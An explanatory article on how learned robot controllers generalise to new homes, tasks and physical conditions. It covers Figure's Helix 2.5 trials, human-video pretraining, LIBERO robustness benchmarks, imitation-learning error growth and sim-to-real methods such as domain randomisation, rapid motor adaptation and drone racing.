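Figure's text gives 9 per cent for the policy without Index, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3 per cent. A trial counted as a failure if the robot only partly finished the task, if it ran out of time (one minute per toy, for example, or three per towel) or if a person had to step in for safety. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 adds, in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), that the evaluation was blind, which normally means the people scoring a trial don't know which policy is running.

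With 420 trials, chance alone could have moved the result by a few points. If the trials were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420) = 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points, which gives a range of about 52 to 61 per cent. For a single task with 140 trials, the margin is about 8 points. The robot's lower score on toys is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the difference between beds and towels could be.

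The trials were not independent, though. There were 14 per home on average, and a narrow bedroom or a slippery table could make several of them fail. A standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of trials per home and ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same home. If ρ were 0.1, the margin would grow by half, to about 7 points. If every trial in a home had the same result, the 420 trials would provide only as much information as 30, and the margin would be 18 points. That can't be the case here, because the robot succeeded at least once in every home but failed in 44 per cent of trials.

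Even a margin of 18 points would leave a clear gap between 8 and 56 per cent. But none of these margins applies to homes unlike the 30 tested, which were all rentals in one prosperous region. A journalist for the Chinese site 极客公园 thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes.

The comparison also uses a weak baseline, a network that starts from random weights and has to learn to see, move and fold towels from the task data alone. Its failure shows that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than starting from a vision-language model or from other robots' data, as π0.5 did.

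### When video of people helps a robot

People can record themselves far more cheaply than they can operate robots. Figure's *Introducing Index* reported in August 2026 that contributors in 108 countries were uploading 30 minutes of video every second. Each 1,000 hours contained 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. Figure discards videos that are too similar to ones it has already accepted, which makes the collection smaller but more varied.

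爱范儿 reports that none of the three test tasks made up more than 1.90 per cent of the pretraining data. But a small share of Index can still be a lot of video. Contributors upload 30 minutes of video a second, or 43,200 hours a day, and 1.9 per cent of that is about 820 hours. Figure's filters remove some of it, but Helix 2.5 may well have learned from a very large number of people making beds before it was trained on any of the task data.

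Kareer and colleagues studied more directly when such video begins to help. They filmed people for 14 hours in total, using head-mounted cameras and, in some versions, wrist cameras. Software located 17 points on each hand and turned their motion into the same kind of numbers that describe a robot's hand. It could not reliably measure how far a human hand was open, so the robots learned only from robot data when to close their grippers.

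The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts of human video and robot data from the most similar task. Each test included something that had appeared only in the human video.

| Task | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The test home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
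| Sort eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

For the spice rack and dresser tasks, someone had already filmed three hours of video per task in the test home. The robot had never been there, but its training data included the home, so these results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar homes than Figure's. In the egg test, the robot trained without human video could put eggs into cartons but sorted them almost at random. With the video, it learned to sort them using movements it already knew.

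Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models pretrained on different shares of the available combinations of scene and task. Human video did not help models pretrained on none or a quarter of these combinations, but it clearly helped those pretrained on three quarters or all of them. Adding data from other types of robot to the pretraining increased the gains further. On the dresser task, human video helped only when the model had pretrained on more than half of the combinations, and below that level it may have made performance worse.

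The researchers suggest that varied pretraining leads a network to represent human and robot hands similarly. When they plotted the network's internal values in two dimensions, human and robot data formed separate groups in models with little pretraining and overlapped in models with more. This fits their explanation, but the overlap could also be a side effect of other improvements that came with pretraining.

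Kareer and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Figure's. They found that human video was useless without plenty of varied robot data beforehand, while Helix 2.5 learned from human video first and improved a lot. The amount of video probably explains much of the difference, since contributors upload 14 hours of video to Index in about 28 seconds. The robot's body may matter too, because a humanoid with two hands is more like the people in the videos than a robot with grippers is.

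### Is 56 per cent generalisation?

Two roboticists criticised Figure's result within days, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Tony Zhao, co-founder of the rival company Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and that a robot with 183 failures in 420 trials is not reliable. Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, said the numbers prove that imitation learning does not generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

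Sunday reports that its ACT-2 model succeeded in 778 of 785 clothes-folding trials, or 99.1 per cent. DeepTech深科技's *机器人进家门就能直接干活？* (2026) says these trials covered nine types of clothing and unfamiliar homes. But each of Sunday's trials involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. If each towel had the same independent chance of success, Figure's 62 per cent success rate implies about 89 per cent per towel. On the same assumption, Sunday's robot would fold four garments in a row 96 per cent of the time. The different units therefore explain only part of the gap. The rest may be because Sunday concentrated on one family of tasks, and because Figure's task also required walking and whole-body movement.

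The toy result looks less poor after the same calculation. To clear all 14 toys 40 per cent of the time, a robot has to succeed with each toy about 94 per cent of the time. That happens to equal π0.5's out-of-distribution score, in which each step earned credit.

Ensslen counts every failure in a new home as a failure to generalise, but some of them would have happened in a familiar home too. A fair test would compare the same policy's success rates in new homes and in homes from its training data. Figure's nearest equivalent is a comparison of two models on one task. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data, although only Helix 02 had trained in the place where it performed the task. This suggests that the new homes were not the main cause of failure, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure. Zhao's objection is stronger, because the kind of error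 that broke a glass matters little to the customer.

### Would more data be enough?

Companies that favour more pretraining can reply that the 56 per cent would rise with more of it. Figure trained four models of the same size on the same task data, giving each twice as much Index data as the last. Each doubling lowered the error in predicting the robot's next movement. From the first three models, Figure predicted the fourth one's error to within 0.54 per cent of the total change.

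Generalist AI found a similar pattern with 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, and described it with a power law:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

Here L is the prediction error after further training on a task, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the measurements. The value of α determines how quickly the error falls as the data grows. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would lower the error by 7 per cent, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. Generalist AI's models with 1 billion weights stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

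Developers measure prediction error on recordings, where the robot's own mistakes can't build up, so it doesn't show how often a robot would fail at a task. Figure has published success rates for only two amounts of Index data, none and all, so nobody outside the company can plot success rate against amount of data, which is what customers would care about. Generalist AI measured success on real robots and found that it rose with more pretraining. The best results, up to 99 per cent, also used more than 550 hours of data for the tasks themselves.

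For Figure's robot to clear 14 toys 99 per cent of the time, its failure rate per toy would still have to fall from about 6 per cent to 0.07 per cent, a factor of nearly 90. More pretraining may provide some of this improvement, but developers may also have to find the most common causes of failure and train on those.

### Unfamiliar robots

A new robot body changes the camera images and the effect of each command. Data from other robots still help, as the π0.5 comparison showed, but less than data from the robot itself. Kareer and colleagues recorded 400 demonstrations of table-clearing on one type of arm and used them to train a different type. The second arm improved, but less than it did with its own data. Human video had a similar effect, which supports the idea of treating people as another type of robot.

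*Zero-Shot to New Robots* (Dream Labs, October 2026) describes Dream-1, a model that can control many two-armed robots without any data from them. The company's clips show it working on real robots from several makers, including the PR2, an 18-year-old research robot, and on 27 robots in simulation. Dream Labs chose which clips to publish, so they show that the model can succeed but not how often. The robots all have two arms with simple two-fingered grippers, so the clips only show transfer between similar bodies. A humanoid hand or a legged robot would be a harder test.

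### Directing skills the robot already has

Another approach is to keep the robot's existing skills and let a general model decide which to use. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen that was new to the robot. The G1 had a small library of skills, none of them trained for that kitchen: walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it.

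The robot first explores the kitchen, with GPT Astra choosing where to look. Cameras and a laser scanner record what is there, and GPT Astra uses the recordings to build a simulation of it. When a person gives an instruction, GPT Astra picks a skill and a target, then uses the result to choose the next action.

In one demonstration, the robot gathered bags of coffee on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons of milk and juice. In another, a person asked for medicine that was out of sight. GPT Astra found the correct drawer in its stored images, and the robot opened it and handed over the medicine. Two tasks in one kitchen are too few to estimate a success rate.

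Helix 2.5 started work in Figure's homes without a map, whereas the G1 in HomeBody had already explored and mapped the kitchen, so the kitchen was new in a different sense. GPT Astra's weights stayed the same, but the map gave it information about the new setting. Mapping a home first seems a reasonable requirement for a household robot, since a tour of the house takes far less effort than retraining.

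The map also helps because vision-language models are poor at judging angles and shapes from pictures, while a laser scanner can measure distances directly.

HomeBody shifts some of the work from movement to reasoning. A VLA has to learn from demonstrations that spoiled milk belongs in the bin, or inherit this from its vision-language model, whereas GPT Astra can infer it from the instruction and the label. But HomeBody's skills still have to work on unfamiliar cartons and drawer handles. When Kareer and colleagues used human video to improve only how their model chose steps, the part that controlled movement sometimes misinterpreted those steps. Told to pick up a spice bottle, it reached for bottles that were already on the tray. HomeBody reduces this risk by marking the target in the camera image instead of describing it in words.

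A robot's library of skills also limits which chores it can do. Picking things up and putting them down is enough for moving cartons and coffee bags. To make a bed, the robot would need another skill for pulling a duvet flat, and that skill would have to work on duvets and beds it had never touched.

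## Which changes make a trained robot fail?

An unfamiliar home has new lighting, furniture and objects all at once, so a success rate such as Helix 2.5's 56 per cent doesn't show which change caused the failures. In a simulator, researchers can repeat a task and change one thing at a time.

Many of them use variants of LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed *LIBERO* for robots that learn one task after another, and recorded 50 demonstrations of each. Developers of VLAs now commonly use 40 of the tasks. Ten of these differ in where things are, ten in the object, ten in the goal, and the other ten are longer.

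Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the usual test repeats the training tasks with the same instruction, objects, background and goal. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A robot that replayed a memorised movement could therefore score close to 100 per cent, just as copying the nearest training throw works for familiar speeds.

### One change at a time

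*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to these tasks and tested ten models, some of which were versions of the same model. The table shows success rates for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the open model OpenVLA, and for π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

| Change | What the researchers varied | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average drop, all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.1% | 94.2% | |
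| Camera | Distance (up to double), position around the scene (within cones of 15 to 75 degrees) or direction (2 to 10 degrees) | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 points |
| Starting posture | Joint positions, by 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians, so 6 to 29 degrees) | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 points |
| Image quality | Blur and other distortions | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 points |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 points |
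| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 points |
| Wording | Longer or less direct instructions | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 points |
| Background | Textures of walls, floors and tables | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 points |

Only the external camera moved in this test. OpenVLA-OFT also has a camera on the robot's wrist, and a version without it succeeded 16.8 per cent of the time after the external camera moved. Wrist cameras also help when the lighting changes. When the researchers blacked out the external camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts. Three other models, which have only an external camera, account for much of the average drop under new lighting, with success rates falling by 50 to 72 percentage points.

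In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) also found that posture mattered and lighting had little effect. They measured how much of its normal success rate a model kept after each change, so a model whose success rate fell from 80 to 40 per cent would score 50. The average score for π0.5 and another model, DeepThinkVLA, stayed between 92 and 103 when they varied the diffuse light. When they varied the starting posture, it ranged from 14 to 89, depending on the size of the change.

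Further training helped much more with camera changes than with posture changes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent after camera changes, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent after posture changes. The camera failures therefore seem to come mostly from a shortage of examples. The same may be true of the posture failures, if the new runs varied posture too little.

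Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. The best model in the original study succeeded on 69.6 per cent of the benchmark's 10,030 tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0 per cent for a model trained only on standard LIBERO, where it scored 96.8 per cent. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent for its own model and 85.7 per cent for π0.5. The *ΔWAM* model succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time after posture changes, so not all VLAs share that weakness. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remained difficult.

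### Ignored instructions

The small drop for new wording could mean that the models understood the instructions or ignored them. Fei and colleagues checked by giving OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. It did about as well as before on the ten tasks with different objects, but much worse on the long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

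Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour. A robot still fetched the salad dressing, as it had in training, when its instruction was a meaningless string of letters. When the researchers put alphabet soup in place of the dressing, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the robot reached for the usual spot and grasped at air.

In many LIBERO tasks, a robot can tell what to do from the picture alone, because the same arrangement of objects always came with the same instruction in training. A network can then reach a low training error without using the instruction. In the original LIBERO study, full task descriptions helped the robots no more than task numbers did, which was an early sign of this.

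Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, add that each demonstration contains many pairs of pictures and movements but only one instruction, so robot data vary much less in language than in pictures or movements. They first trained without language the part of their model that generates movements, then added instructions. On LIBERO-PRO's tests with a different target object, this model succeeded 12 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the group of tasks, while π0.5 never exceeded 1 per cent.

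### The right movement in the wrong place

A robot that has memorised a movement also fails when the target object is in a new position. When Zhou and colleagues moved the object by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, and π0.5's did at about 0.4 units. The arm still went towards the old position.

π0's drop in LIBERO-Plus was much smaller, at 24 points, but the layout test there includes scenes that add objects without moving the target, and π0 handled those well. LIBERO-PRO's position test swaps objects around, so a robot that repeats its training movement always fails.

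Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, investigated which part of a trained robot's behaviour fails. They changed one element of a training task at a time, mostly to produce new combinations of familiar elements.

| Change | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Different destination | 40.5% | 13.5% |
| Different target object | 25.0% | 1.5% |
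| Object never handled in training | 49.5% | 34.5% |
| Same task in a different scene | 41.0% | 6.5% |

They split the chance of completing a step, such as a grasp, into two factors:

P(success) = P(reaching the right place) × P(success once there)

To find out whether π0.5 still had the skill of grasping, the researchers moved the gripper close to the correct object, in a position and posture taken from the demonstrations. π0.5 then took over with its weights unchanged. On eight of the changed tasks, this raised its rate of successful grasps from 64.5 to 95.8 per cent, so it still had the skill but had been using it in the wrong place.

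Their full method, ReGuide, also monitors the rest of the task and steps in when needed. With it, π0.5 completed 94.5 per cent of the changed tasks, or 87.5 per cent when ReGuide had to locate objects from camera images instead of reading their positions from the simulator. When the researchers replaced π0.5's own actions after the first handover with a fixed routine that lowered and closed the gripper, success fell to 38.1 per cent. Much of the success with ReGuide therefore depended on π0.5's own actions. OpenVLA-OFT reached only 70.8 per cent with ReGuide, partly because it still often failed after reaching the right place.

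Joining familiar skills into a longer task is also difficult. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when asked to do both. Xiao and colleagues tested 12 VLAs on multi-stage tasks outside the LIBERO training distribution. The average success rate was 2.8 per cent, and nine of the models never succeeded.

### Several changes at once

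Suppose new lighting leaves a robot with 80 per cent of its usual successes and a moved camera leaves it with 70 per cent. If the effects were independent, both changes together would leave 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes and found that it consistently did worse than you would expect from multiplying the separate effects. Tests that change one factor at a time will therefore tend to overestimate how well such a robot copes with a new home.

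Xiao and colleagues combined more changes and averaged the results over all 12 models:

| Combined changes | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|
| Starting posture, random errors in movements | 16.5% |
| Object size, random errors in movements, shifted image, camera height | 8.5% |
| Eight changes, including background, lighting and partly covered images | 2.9% |

These figures are closer to a worst case than to what a robot would face in an ordinary home, because the researchers chose combinations that badly hurt the performance of both their reference models without reducing both to zero. The number of changes rises from two to eight, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss comes from interactions between changes.

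Fine-tuning π0.5 on the four-change combination raised its score on that combination by 31.8 points, while fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus data raised it by 10.9. Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger gain to their targeted choice of training data. But LIBERO-Plus doesn't vary object size or add errors to the robot's movements, so its data also lacked two of the four changes in the test.

### Do the studies agree?

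In the studies of robot arms, performance consistently fell most when the robot was asked for a different object or a new combination of familiar elements. Changing the arm's starting posture also greatly reduced performance in both studies that measured it, although newer models are less affected. Changes in lighting and background usually have the smallest effect, at least for robots with a wrist camera.

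Studies disagree about how much harm moving the camera does. In LIBERO-Plus, it was the most harmful change on average. But in *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, Salimpour and Hazara (2026) fine-tuned five models to drive a simulated wheeled robot, and the best, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, still succeeded about 70 per cent of the time or more after changes to the scene, the camera view or the starting position.

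The difference may come from the precision each task requires. A driving command counted as a success if the robot stopped within half a metre of the right place, while an arm that misses a bowl by a few centimetres drops it. The robot also had a forward-facing camera and a record of its own movement, and moving the external camera changed neither. Image classifiers, which have only one picture to work from, often fail on unfamiliar viewpoints.

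Like the arms, the wheeled robots had more trouble when the meaning of the command changed. None of the models coped well with commands that used distances missing from training, such as "move 2.5 meters forward", and all had trouble with unfamiliar target objects. GR00T failed when told to visit familiar objects in a new order. π0.5 followed some new orders but didn't always finish the route. However, the models had only ten training runs for that task, which is very few for learning that word order matters.

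Rewording instructions also gives mixed results. GR00T and π0.5 both still worked when "human" replaced "person", but only GR00T could find a chair described as "the object to sit on". These models were using the words, so their success is better evidence of understanding than OpenVLA-OFT's tolerance of new wording.

### How small errors grow

A policy trained by behaviour cloning can cause its own distribution shift even if nothing in the room changes, because its small errors accumulate and take the robot to states no demonstrator visited.

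When a policy is trained to imitate a demonstrator, its expected number of mistakes in a task of T steps can be as high as εT², where ε is its average error rate in the states that the demonstrator visits (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*).

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a policy has a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake at the first step but otherwise makes none in familiar states. Its average error rate in those states is 0.1/100 = 0.001. If it never recovers from that first mistake, it gets all 100 steps wrong in one run out of ten, an average of 10 mistakes per run. This is the worst case for that error rate, 0.001 × 100². With 200 steps and the same error rate, the worst case is an average of 40 mistakes per run, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the worst case.

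The remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects corrections in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

If the final policy has an error rate of ε in the states it reaches itself, it makes only εT mistakes on average over T steps. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

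But this ε is harder to achieve, because the policy that never recovers makes mistakes in 10 per cent of the states it reaches and would first have to learn how to recover. The orbit network trained on noisy positions similarly learned to correct its own errors.

Some mistakes also add more than one step's worth of cost. The general bound on the extra cost is uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. u is small if the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, but it may be as large as T if the mistake can't be undone, as when the robot drops a glass. The bound is then εT² again.

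Xiao and colleagues tested how sensitive two current robot-control models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, are to small slips by adding random errors to the robots' movements. The models kept between 30 and 91 per cent of their normal success rate on average, depending on the settings.

### Do simulated failures predict real ones?

Scores on simulated benchmarks depend on details that papers often leave out. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *vla-eval* that taking the robot's own position from the wrong source cut the LIBERO score of the model X-VLA from 97.8 to 42 per cent. With the right settings, they reproduced the published LIBERO scores of six models to within about 2 points. But 81 per cent of the more than 500 models in their survey had results on only one benchmark, so there is little evidence that a good score on one simulator predicts a good score on another, let alone on a real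 robot.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between simulation and a real robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 250 demonstrations of five tasks with a real arm. It succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts at those tasks, but in only 15 of 100 with new combinations or unfamiliar objects. In simulation, similar changes had reduced its success rate from 94 to 39 per cent. ReGuide raised the real robot's success rate on the changed tasks to 90 per cent, close to its result in simulation. The real robot therefore failed in the same way as the simulated one, and the same method fixed it, but its success rate fell further. The real tests also used different tasks and training data.

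Salimpour and Hazara trained GR00T only in simulation, then ran it on a real wheeled robot. Changing the camera view again did not hurt performance as long as the target stayed visible, but they report only three runs.

In real homes, π0.5 completed 94 per cent of the steps when putting unfamiliar kinds of object into drawers, but in simulation it almost never succeeded on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks. The difference is probably due to the training data. The version tested in homes had learned from about a hundred different places, while the simulated one had been fine-tuned on a small set of nearly identical scenes. The failures on LIBERO-PRO are therefore a better guide to how a robot fine-tuned on a few demonstrations in one room will perform than to how one trained in many homes will.

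## Why do controllers trained in simulation work on real ground?

Controllers trained in simulation often work on real walking robots and racing drones. Engineers have run them, with no further training, on mud and in gusts of air that no simulator reproduces exactly. Much of this apparently strong out-of-distribution generalisation comes from how developers choose the training distribution.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and a training program adjusts its weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. A walking robot might earn reward for moving forward and lose some for jerky movements. This takes far more practice than a real robot could do without breaking down. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a simulated four-legged robot for 1.2 billion steps in about a day on a desktop computer. At 100 decisions a second,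 that is more than four months of continuous walking.

### Practising in many slightly different worlds

A policy that practises in a single simulated world may rely on details that are wrong in reality, such as the exact strength of a motor. Domain randomisation means varying a simulator's physics and appearance during training so that reality falls within the range covered. Write ξ for the simulator's adjustable quantities and p(ξ) for the distribution that the developer chooses for them. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) gives the objective as finding the policy π that will

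maximise E_ξ∼p(ξ) [ E_π,ξ [ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ]

Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count slightly less. The inner average covers many runs in one simulated world, and the outer average covers all the worlds in the range. Training works as follows:

1. Draw a value for each quantity in ξ.
2. Run the policy in a simulator with those values until the robot falls or time runs out.
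3. Adjust the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.
4. Draw new values and repeat.

The table gives ranges for two four-legged Unitree robots. The first three ranges come from Kumar and colleagues, and the last comes from *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020).

| Quantity | Training range | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient of the ground | 0.05 (like wet ice) to 4.5 (almost no slipping) | A1 |
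| Extra load | 0 to 6 kg, on a robot of about 12 kg | A1 |
| Motor strength | 90 to 110% of normal | A1 |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 20 milliseconds | Laikago |

A simulator can also vary conditions that barely change in natural data. Gravity is practically the same everywhere on Earth, but *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) describes a drone policy that trained under many different strengths of gravity. The policy had to learn to adjust its thrust based on its own velocity. The same correction works on a real drone when a low battery or an error in its assumed mass upsets the balance between thrust and weight.

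### Robust but slow

Suppose a robot has to run round a flat bend with a radius of 1 m. The fastest it can go without slipping is

v = √(μgr)

where μ is the friction coefficient and r is the radius. If μ is 0.8 in every training run, the robot can learn to take the bend at 2.8 m/s, and it will slip on anything smoother. If μ varies from 0.6 to 1.0 and falls are very costly, the best fixed speed is 2.4 m/s. With a range from 0.2 to 1.4 it drops to 1.4 m/s, even on ground where 3.7 m/s would be safe. A wider range therefore makes the policy more robust and more cautious.

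Xie and colleagues measured this effect on the Laikago, whose top trotting speed was 1.1 m/s without randomisation and 0.9 m/s with it.

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) estimated the physical constants of two sizes of racing drone from flight data. They then trained networks in simulators that randomised those constants by different amounts, up to 30 per cent. The table shows the larger drone's results in three 12-second flights per network.

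| Randomisation | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in reality | Average real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59–60 | 8–13 | 7.0–7.5 m/s |
| ±10% | 58 | 46–47 | 8.6–8.7 m/s |
| ±20% | 58 | 48–49 | 8.1–8.2 m/s |
| ±30% | 48 | 41–42 | 7.0 m/s |

The network trained without randomisation did best in the simulator and by far the worst in reality, so a developer who chose by simulated score would have picked the wrong network.

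Randomising the wrong quantity can make a robot less robust. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, training with randomisation raised the delay a policy could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds. But it reduced the extra mass the robot could carry from 18 to 9 kg, and the sideways push it could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons. The real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so the extra tolerance was useless. They recommend randomising only the quantities that a simulator is likely to get badly wrong.

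### Working out the ground while walking

A robot given the exact friction could take the bend at 1.4 m/s on slippery ground and 3.7 m/s on rough ground. That value is available in simulation but not on a real robot. Teacher-student training therefore first trains a teacher policy that receives the true values from the simulator, then trains a student policy to infer what it needs from the robot's recent movements.

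In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues used this method for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The teacher received the height of the ground around each foot, the friction and the contact forces. The student received only a history of measurements from the robot's joints and motion sensors, and learned to reproduce the teacher's actions and internal summary of the terrain. They trained the student using DAgger, with the teacher as the expert, so that it also learned to recover from its own mistakes.

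Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), the method of Kumar and colleagues, keeps the teacher's policy and replaces only its source of information:

in training: z = encoder(true load, friction, motor strengths, ground height)

in use: ẑ = φ(states and actions from the last 0.5 seconds)

at both stages: next action = π(current state, previous action, z or ẑ)

The eight numbers in the vector z summarise how the robot should adjust its behaviour. The network φ learns to estimate them in simulation, where the true z is available for comparison. On the robot, φ updates its estimate 10 times a second, while π outputs movement commands 100 times a second.

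The estimate is possible because the same command has different results in different conditions. If a robot pushes itself forward with 60 newtons and accelerates at 5 m/s², its mass is 12 kg. If the same push gives only 3.3 m/s², the mass is 18 kg, so the robot is carrying 6 kg. Engineers call this system identification, and normally do it in separate tests before using a machine. The student network does it while the robot walks, without changing its weights. It uses the robot's last few steps to estimate the current conditions, just as we used a single throw on the Moon to predict other throws there.

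The robot doesn't need the true physical values. A heavy load and weak motors can have much the same effect on its movements, and may call for the same response. Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulations with slightly wider ranges than in training:

| What the policy receives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| True z | 76.2% |
| z estimated from recent movement (RMA) | 73.5% |
| No information about conditions (plain randomisation) | 62.4% |
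| Physical values estimated from recent movement | 56.5% |

Adaptation doesn't always help, though. Ferede and colleagues tried giving their drone networks past states, past actions or even the true physical constants, and none clearly improved results in simulation. They suggest longer training might change this. Precise, frequent measurements of the drone's current motion may also have already given the network most of the information it needed.

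### Mud, snow and stairs

Lee and colleagues trained the ANYmal robot's controller in simulation, only on rigid ground such as hills and steps. The training program chose terrain that the controller could cross between 50 and 90 per cent of the time, so the terrain became more difficult as the controller improved. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water without further training. It averaged 0.45 m/s on moss and 0.34 m/s in mud, while a conventional controller managed about 0.20 m/s on each and often fell. In an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the learned controller drove two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure.

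Kumar and colleagues' smaller A1 robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 80 per cent of trials on piles of pebbles or cement and 70 per cent on the stairs of a hiking trail, though it had never practised on stairs. Most of their indoor comparisons used only five trials per condition, so those percentages are rough.

Neither robot used cameras to see the ground. Lee and colleagues point out that their robot would walk off a cliff if told to, and that it walked cautiously because it had to feel its way. The A1 sometimes failed after a sudden drop on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once.

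Mud was new to ANYmal, but its effects on the robot may have been less new. The policy received only joint positions, body motion and similar measurements. A foot sliding in mud probably produces readings much like those from a foot sliding on slippery rock, and a leg caught in a bush produces readings like those from a leg caught on a step. An image classifier would receive very different pictures of mud and rock, or of a bush and a step. The robot's lack of vision may therefore have helped it, because these visual differences never reached the policy.

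### From one laboratory to a public race

In 2022 a drone called Swift raced three human champions on a 75-metre laboratory track. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. Of its 10 defeats, four followed collisions with the opponent, four followed collisions with a gate, and two came because the human was faster.

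To train Swift, researchers recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured how the drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's, and added those differences to the simulator for further training. They did not randomise the drone's physics. Swift was therefore racing close to its training distribution, on a track and a drone that its simulator had been corrected to match. Its vision also depended on the track looking the same as in training, so a change of lighting could make it fail, and it had not learned to recover from a crash.

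A rival policy trained with domain randomisation could not finish a lap in simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift used real flight data.

Randomisation did better in a public race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe the winning drone, which beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament with a single camera and no outside tracking system. Its control network, trained in simulation, sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. For most of the team's networks, the training program varied nearly every physical constant by 40 or 50 per cent. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, contrasts this win on an outside organiser's track with the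 earlier win in a controlled laboratory.

The team's most reliable network succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights. Simulation predicted lap times well, but it predicted crashes poorly because the simulator did not accurately model errors in estimating the drone's position from camera images. Only the control network went from simulation to reality unaided, since the team used real flights to correct the camera's assumed angle after crashes and repairs.

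A single controller can now adapt to very different drones. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate teacher for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained one student to imitate them all. The student has only 2,084 weights, and its short-term memory lets it adjust to an unfamiliar drone within milliseconds. They tested it on 10 real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kg, and some tests included wind or different propellers.

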